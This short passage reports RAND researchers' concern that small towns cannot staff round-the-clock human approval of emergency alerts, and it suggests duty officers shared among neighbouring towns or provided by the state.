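RAND's researchers think smaller places may fall behind without shared support. A town's only emergency coordinator can't approve alerts day and night while also testing software, keeping logs and running exercises. If the town requires a person to approve every alert, overnight alerts will have to wait until somebody wakes up unless the town has a duty officer, whom it could share with neighbouring towns or the state could provide.
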